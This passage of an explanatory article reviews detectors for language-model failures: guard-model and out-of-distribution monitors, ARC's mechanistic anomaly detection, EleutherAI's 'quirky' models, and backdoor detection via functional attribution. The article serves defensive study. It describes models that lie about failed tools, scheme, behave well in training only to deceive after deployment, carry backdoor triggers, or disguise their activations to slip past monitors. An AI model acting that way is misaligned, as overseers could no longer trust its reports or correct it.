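| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

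The paper's own averages are higher, at 38.8% and 45.7%, because they include the familiar kind of harm, which both monitors catch about 91% of the time. When the kind of failure is new, the better monitor misses about 61% of cases.

Perplexity works poorly on the tool failures because only a few words are unusual. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If four of them instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to about 2.3. Flattery affects many more words, and if half the tokens instead have a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises to about 4.5.

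Out-of-distribution detection can also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. The same combination flagged only 8.5% of the deceptive conversations with hidden tool use.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. This repair takes little data, but somebody has to recognise the harmless novelty first. There was no separate test of harmful Swahili conversations, so the result does not show whether the repaired detector would accept those too.

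The OOD scores were still worth adding, because with them a monitor built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger. More varied training data helped less reliably. Training a guard model on six of the failures helped it detect the seventh in some cases, such as scheming, but made little difference in most.

### Near and distant text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text encoders convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then measures how well a new prompt fits among the safe ones.

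At a threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, the detector flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when the harmful ones came from OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. The better of its two versions flagged 78% of safe prompts when the harmful ones came from BeaverTails and 81% when they came from XSTest.

As in the image tests, a difference in style may explain part of the good result, since the safe prompts were instructions to an assistant rather than tweets. The results of simpler scores also seem to depend on the kind of novelty tested. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that plain cosine distance between embeddings is highly effective for OOD detection, but most of the standard OOD scores that Ganguly and colleagues tried on toxic text flagged over 90% of safe prompts. A reviewer should therefore ask for safe and harmful examples that match in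 topic, length and style.

### Asking why the model gave its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual internal processing instead of unusual input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, proposed it in 2022. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The argument runs as follows:

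1. Developers collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears to be safe and really is.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal calculations, for why it predicts a diamond on camera in those cases. Roughly, the diamond stays where it is and keeps reflecting light in the same way.
3. On a new input, the model again predicts a diamond on camera.
4. They check whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction. If the model predicts a diamond because a thief will leave a fake, it does not, and the detector raises an alarm.

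In principle this could catch what an OOD detector misses, because a model can process a familiar input in an abnormal way. Christiano hopes it would also expose a model that behaves well in training only to survive, then gives false answers after deployment to pursue its own goal. This could work if honest and strategic answers come from different mechanisms, even when they use the same parts of the model. But "the same reason" has to be defined narrowly enough, because a model that pursued that goal all along would have the same underlying motive for its good behaviour and its false answers.

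ARC also sketches how to handle several reasons at once. Developers assume that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. They then trust a new prediction only if every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases also explains it.

Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two cover 99.5%, so the third could be bad, and the detector flags a prediction that depends on it. It accepts a prediction that depends on the second, because the other two cover only 90.5%. This rule also causes false alarms when a mechanism is rare but harmless.

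### Harmless novelty changes the reasons too

Christiano himself states the main objection, which is the Swahili problem again, this time inside the model. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because somebody tampers with the cameras. If the trusted cases contain no attempted thefts, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the detector may flag both.

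This may be acceptable for some uses, since people can inspect whatever the detector flags, provided that harmless novelties are rare enough and there is time to inspect them. ARC's more ambitious answer uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether the two readings agree because of the diamond, and accept a new defence without accepting tampering.

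Nobody has turned this into a working method. In a later account of ARC's research, one of its researchers writes that the idea still lacks a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. The experiments so far test the simpler question of whether statistics of a model's internal activity differ from those on trusted inputs.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built models that make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" is in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a detector flagged the models' untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that a detector could do this just by detecting the name.

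In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic, judging sentiment and comparing city populations. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained any of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained any of 16 "Bob-like" names. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

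The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each type, so even normal test prompts differed from the trusted ones. Some detectors used the model's activations, and others used attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if the activity of one part of the model were replaced, for example by its average. The table gives the average AUROC for separating Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

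| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, isolation from neighbouring points | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, isolation from neighbouring points | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with unlabelled test data also available | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Rephrasing the question and checking whether the answer changed did no better than guessing on Mistral, scoring 0.506. The method in the last row of the table needs a batch of test cases in advance, so its result does not show that a detector would catch the first abnormal answer in service.

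The averages combine very different results. On the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.976. On city populations, the best detector reached 0.987 with Mistral but only 0.581 with Llama. Llama never properly learned the Bob behaviour on three other tasks, so low scores there are not detection failures. Llama did learn the behaviour for populations and sentiment, but detection was also poor on those tasks.

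In the population task, the correct answers also changed from all "true" in the easy Alice questions to all "false" in the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept the task to see whether detectors could handle such a shift, and Mistral's detectors mostly did.

Using several detectors at once would not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97. Attribution scores were less correlated with activation scores, at 0.60, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

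The detectors also separated the two types of prompt about as well when Bob's rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. That is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for an unusual process. But if a safety case relies on the detectors to catch wrong answers, alarms raised on right answers are false alarms.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's but unmistakable, so a model can develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice but that these detectors don't reliably flag. EleutherAI has since given the work lower priority.

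### A newer method that does not use activations

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report much better results with a different test. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss (a measure of error) on trusted examples and on a new input. For the new input, they treat the model's own answer as correct. If the model handles the new input in the same way as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together.

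Suppose three small changes to the weights give losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted example. If the same changes give losses of 2, 4 and 6 on a new input, the correlation is 1, which suggests a shared mechanism. If they give losses of 2, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0, which would count towards an alarm.

They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In the subtlest case, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method had 0.982. When the researchers trained a model to disguise its activations, the AUROCs were 0.660 and 1.000, respectively.

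This is strong evidence that useful information exists outside the activations. But the hostile reply was always the same three words, which a simple text filter could catch. A model that quietly gives worse advice would be a harder test. The method also uses far more computation than a distance score, and it needs examples for which developers trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

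It also leaves the main objection in place. In an experiment with images, pictures of house numbers formed groups well apart from the familiar photographs, just as backdoored images separated from clean ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is general. For a safety case, it means that harmless new inputs may also trigger alarms.

### What a language-model safety case would need

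Suppose a developer wants credit for such a detector in a service that handles a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 contains a new kind of failure. At the average rates Feng and colleagues measured, the combined monitor would catch about four of each day's ten failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If people reviewed the alarms, they would have to find the four real failures among the false ones. If the system instead blocked every flagged reply, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless users a day, and more if many of them wrote in a language missing from the reference data.

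As with the air taxi, the developer would do better to claim that it can detect named failures in a narrower product, such as an assistant that can call only five software tools. Testers can make each tool fail on purpose and count how often the assistant misreports the failure and the monitor misses the false report. The developer may not need an OOD detector to catch these false reports, since ordinary software can compare the assistant's statement with the tool's error log.
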